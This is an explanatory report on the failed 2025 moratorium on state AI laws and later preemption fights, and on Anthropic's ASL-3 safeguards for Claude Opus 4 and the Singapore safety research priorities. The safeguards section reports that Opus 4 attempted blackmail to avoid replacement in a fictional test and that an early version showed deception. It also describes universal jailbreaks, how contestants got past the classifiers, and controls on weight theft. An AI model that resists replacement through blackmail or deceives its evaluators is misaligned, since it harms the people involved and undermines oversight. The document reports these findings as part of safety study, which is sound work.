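Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the early internet as a precedent at a hearing on 8 May, saying that Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 and that e-commerce had flourished. The comparison is weak because the 1998 moratorium originally lasted three years and stopped states from imposing certain taxes, not from regulating what internet companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a witness at the hearing, was unsure what Cruz's proposed "learning period" meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach.

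No such federal approach existed, which was the critics' main objection. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's chief defenders, accepted that AI needed regulation, but said Congress should write the rules and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's legislature, replied that Congress had failed to regulate social media and privacy and would fail again. The length of the ban supports Bauer-Kahan's argument, because the prospect of strict state laws is one of the main reasons companies ask Congress for a national standard, and a ten-year freeze would have removed that prospect.

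Critics also pointed to existing harms, such as sexual deepfakes and biased hiring tools. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the broad wording could void many kinds of state law and leave nothing in their place. Thierer's answer, that older laws already cover such harms, is only partly right. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination under an old law, but may never learn that software scored the application. Colorado's act would have required the employer to disclose the software's use.

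The last dispute was about states' authority. Congress can override state law when it regulates interstate commerce, but it cannot tell states how to govern. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a preemption law must regulate private parties, for example by giving them a federal right to do something. The moratorium only restricted what states could enforce. Its defenders could have replied that this gave AI companies a right to operate free of state rules, but it isn't clear whether courts would have agreed.

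State legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a protest letter from 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the state's AI Act, supported a moratorium but preferred two to four years. The industry was also divided. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law, partly because companies' own safety policies were voluntary.

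### The Byrd rule and the Senate

The moratorium faced a procedural problem in the Senate under the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matter out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous", for instance because its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Setting the objection aside takes 60 votes.

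House Republicans probably attached the ban on enforcing state laws to the $500 million because the ban itself neither spends nor raises federal money. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP thought they were preparing to argue that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the commercial AI that the Commerce Department was supposed to buy. That argument is contrived, as Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to say.

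Cruz rewrote the moratorium to tie it more closely to spending. His 5 June text required states to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access. A later version applied the condition to just $500 million in new broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed it. States could now keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money, whereas the House version had prohibited enforcement outright. For some states this was an easy choice, because $500 million averages $10 million per state. However, opponents warned that the wording might still put a state's existing BEAD money at risk.

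Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to delete the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

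The margin overstates opposition to preemption. Cruz also voted to delete the provision once it was clear he would lose. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributed the result partly to how Cruz had shaped the ban to fit reconciliation, and noted that he had already promised to revive the proposal.

### The return of preemption

Republicans tried again within months. In September 2025, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, and in November, House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. California Democrat Doris Matsui and other lawmakers wrote to congressional leaders to object, and Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

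Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that the order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to set conditions that could cost those states some of their remaining BEAD money. This revived, in another form, the broadband condition that the Senate had deleted. But an executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to override state laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these federal moves since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

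In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next serious proposal in Congress, a bipartisan draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes its target as laws on AI development. If so, Colorado's rules for employers and lenders would probably survive, but California's rules for model developers might not. The draft also included federal rules for developers of the most advanced models, which answers part of the main objection raised in 2025. One safety group still told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

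In July Obernolte, Trahan and others turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess risks under uniform national standards.

### State laws and the courts in late 2026

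The Justice Department made its first move against a state AI law in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the department asked to join the case two weeks later. It argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race, sex and religion, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court granted the pause on 27 April (Gibson, 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*).

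Colorado's legislature had already delayed the act once, and in May it replaced it with a narrower one that drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The lawsuit continued, and enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The state had weakened the moratorium's best-known target before any court ruled on it, though local businesses and Polis had wanted changes well before the federal government got involved.

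Other states have kept their AI laws in force so far. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and the Justice Department backed the company. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The ruling left the free-speech question open, and xAI has appealed. xAI has also appealed a court's refusal to suspend California's AB 2013, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

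States have since passed laws that the moratorium would have blocked. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the same companies. On 15 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If the House text had become law, OpenAI could at least have argued that California had no power to bring such a case until 2035.

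Congress had not preempted state AI laws when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, although its sponsors can reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A moratorium without federal rules to replace state laws now has little chance, since Democrats opposed it when they were in the minority. A federal standard would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

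## Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards and the Singapore research priorities

On 22 May 2025, the day the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws, Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It had tested both models for dangerous abilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), though no federal law required it to. The RSP is a voluntary set of rules that Anthropic first published in September 2023 and can change with its board's approval.

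### How the policy works

The RSP ties the safeguards on a model to what the model can do. The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 14 May, set four capability thresholds that call for more:

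| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 standards for deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
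| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, plus a written case that Anthropic has contained the risk of models pursuing goals it did not intend |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard |

Anthropic applied the thresholds in four steps:

1. It checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, was enough, and so were six months of accumulated improvements.
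2. If so, it tested whether the model was far enough below every threshold.
3. If it could not show this, it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applied ASL-3.
4. Before release, it confirmed that the ASL-3 safeguards worked and that the model did not need ASL-4.

Doubt therefore counts against the model, which is the policy's most demanding feature. But Anthropic judges its own evidence. One internal team runs the tests, another criticizes the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They consult outside experts but don't need their agreement.

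### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 did not

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it never established this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February that it would put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet found this necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them. It also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

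The main human evidence came from a controlled trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the two models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only ordinary internet resources, while other groups could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

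The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic divides each model group's score by the control group's to get what it calls uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was thus narrowly within the acceptable range. An average of 70 percent instead of 63 would have raised its uplift to 2.8 times, and Anthropic gave an uncertainty of 13 points either way for both averages. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because five times the control group's 25 percent is more than a perfect score. It could therefore only clear a model or be inconclusive, and for Opus 4 it was inconclusive.

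It is also unclear how much a better plan would help a real attacker. Every participant made critical errors, and a written plan doesn't supply laboratory skill, materials or persistence. Anthropic accepted that such trials are much weaker than real-world evidence. It relied on other tests too, including three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon.

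The same specialists found only modest improvement in Sonnet 4, and its uplift was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2. This decision was less secure than the one on Opus 4, partly because the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. The model also scored 0.55 and 0.635 on two long agentic tasks, and Anthropic had said that a score below 0.5 would rule out concern, while one from 0.5 to 0.8 would need more evaluation. The decision risked leaving Sonnet 4 without safeguards it needed, while the Opus 4 decision risked only adding unnecessary ones.

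### What the two standards required

The deployment standard deals with misuse. Anthropic expected that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. These are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on one question after another. Its main defense is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

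Anthropic uses slower but more accurate monitoring to look for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers $1,500 to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal one. Organizations whose legitimate work triggers the classifiers can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after vetting them.

The best evidence that classifiers work came from a public contest, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), that tested an earlier version. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four managed all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The classifiers were a serious obstacle, but a patient group could still overcome them. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller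 and had to block fewer harmless requests.

The RSP required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read it more strictly. The safeguards are weaker, for instance, against someone who needs only a few answers.

The security standard protects model weights, since a stolen copy would run without any classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. These were voluntary, unlike the Diffusion Rule's conditions for storing weights abroad. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval.

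The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and data could leave at 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until theft became very difficult.

These controls are meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. The standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with similar resources.

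ASL-3 does little about a model that misbehaves on its own, and Anthropic tested for such behavior separately. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when told its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early version of the model that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said it had since fixed much of the problem, but it did not have Apollo repeat the tests on the final model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4's behavior posed no major new risk.

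### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in the RSP. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Critics pointed out that this might describe a large share of the technical staff, and that ordinary criminals often break in through an employee's account. They also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time.

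Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that help with weapons would reach large numbers of people more easily through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair argument about amateurs seeking biological weapons, but it does not explain the timing. Outsiders also could not check whether Anthropic had met the earlier standard.

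The wording later led to another dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to resist corporate espionage, because executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to take the weights from the companies' data centers. He thought such a theft unlikely but possible. Anthropic employees answered that ASL-3 protections applied at every cloud provider, and that the scenario fell outside the standard because "insiders" could include people at partner companies. That reading is strained, because the policy lists "internal employees". One of the Anthropic employees offered to press for clearer wording.

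In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the RSP did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give warning that a model was approaching those thresholds.

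Anthropic had dropped that promise openly, though not prominently, in March 2025, writing in the changelog that the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". So Anthropic did not break the policy in force on 22 May. But a commitment that a company can withdraw two months before it falls due gives the public little protection, even if the company follows its own procedure for changing it.

### What remains of ASL-3

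Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

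Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections on its own. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, it must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. For more capable models, Anthropic stopped listing controls in advance and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It therefore abandoned ASL-4 without ever fully defining it.

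In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't honor, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

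Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025 but put the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 the next month. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to show and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. The policy rewrite two weeks later dropped that threshold. The current one is met if a model can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. A separate threshold covers models that could sabotage the companies using them.

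Biological tests had the same problem. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished.

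### The Singapore Consensus

Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not measure Opus 4's capabilities precisely enough. Two weeks before the launch, an international group of scientists had published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which included better measurement among its priorities. The report came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people, and both the United States and China took part, according to Euronews (2025).

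The organizers wanted to show that agreement was still possible after the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration at the Paris AI summit in February. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the Singapore report, told Euronews that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don’t agree about AI safety".

The report divides technical safety research into three areas:

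- **Assessing risk:** measuring what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. This includes making the measurements precise and repeatable, and making it possible for outsiders to audit them.
- **Building trustworthy systems:** specifying how a system should behave, designing it to behave that way and verifying that it does.
- **Monitoring and intervening after deployment:** watching systems in use and being able to stop or correct them. This area also covers tracking AI across society and helping society withstand failures.

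Anthropic's human trial belongs in the first area and its classifiers in the third.

Companies and countries that compete over AI have reasons to keep their research secret. The contributors argued that rivals still gain by sharing some safety work, because it gives nobody much of an advantage and an accident or a terrorist attack would hurt everyone. Their example was Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. They suggested that AI rivals could likewise cooperate on methods for evaluating risk, standards for managing it and some ways of verifying what others are doing.

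Through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, the major developers already share one of the virology tests Anthropic used on Opus 4. But the test was no longer useful for assessing Opus 4, since even Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the human experts. Anthropic also withholds some of its thresholds and results on weapons from the public because they are sensitive. The argument for sharing is weakest for methods that also improve a product, as techniques for making models follow instructions reliably often do, because companies have commercial reasons to keep them private.

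The Consensus was not binding and came with no funding or deadlines, and no participant promised to hold back a model until the research was done. Agreement was also easier to reach than the list of participants suggests, because the drafters started from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and looked for points of broad consensus. Scientists from rival countries can agree that measurement needs work without agreeing on who should act on the results or whether anyone should slow AI development.

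Singapore held a second meeting in 2026 because AI had changed significantly in a year, according to IMDA (2026), the government agency for digital media and communications. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including people from the Shanghai AI Lab, India's technology ministry, the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. They paid more attention to society's resilience and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A companion report covers managing the risks of agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026).
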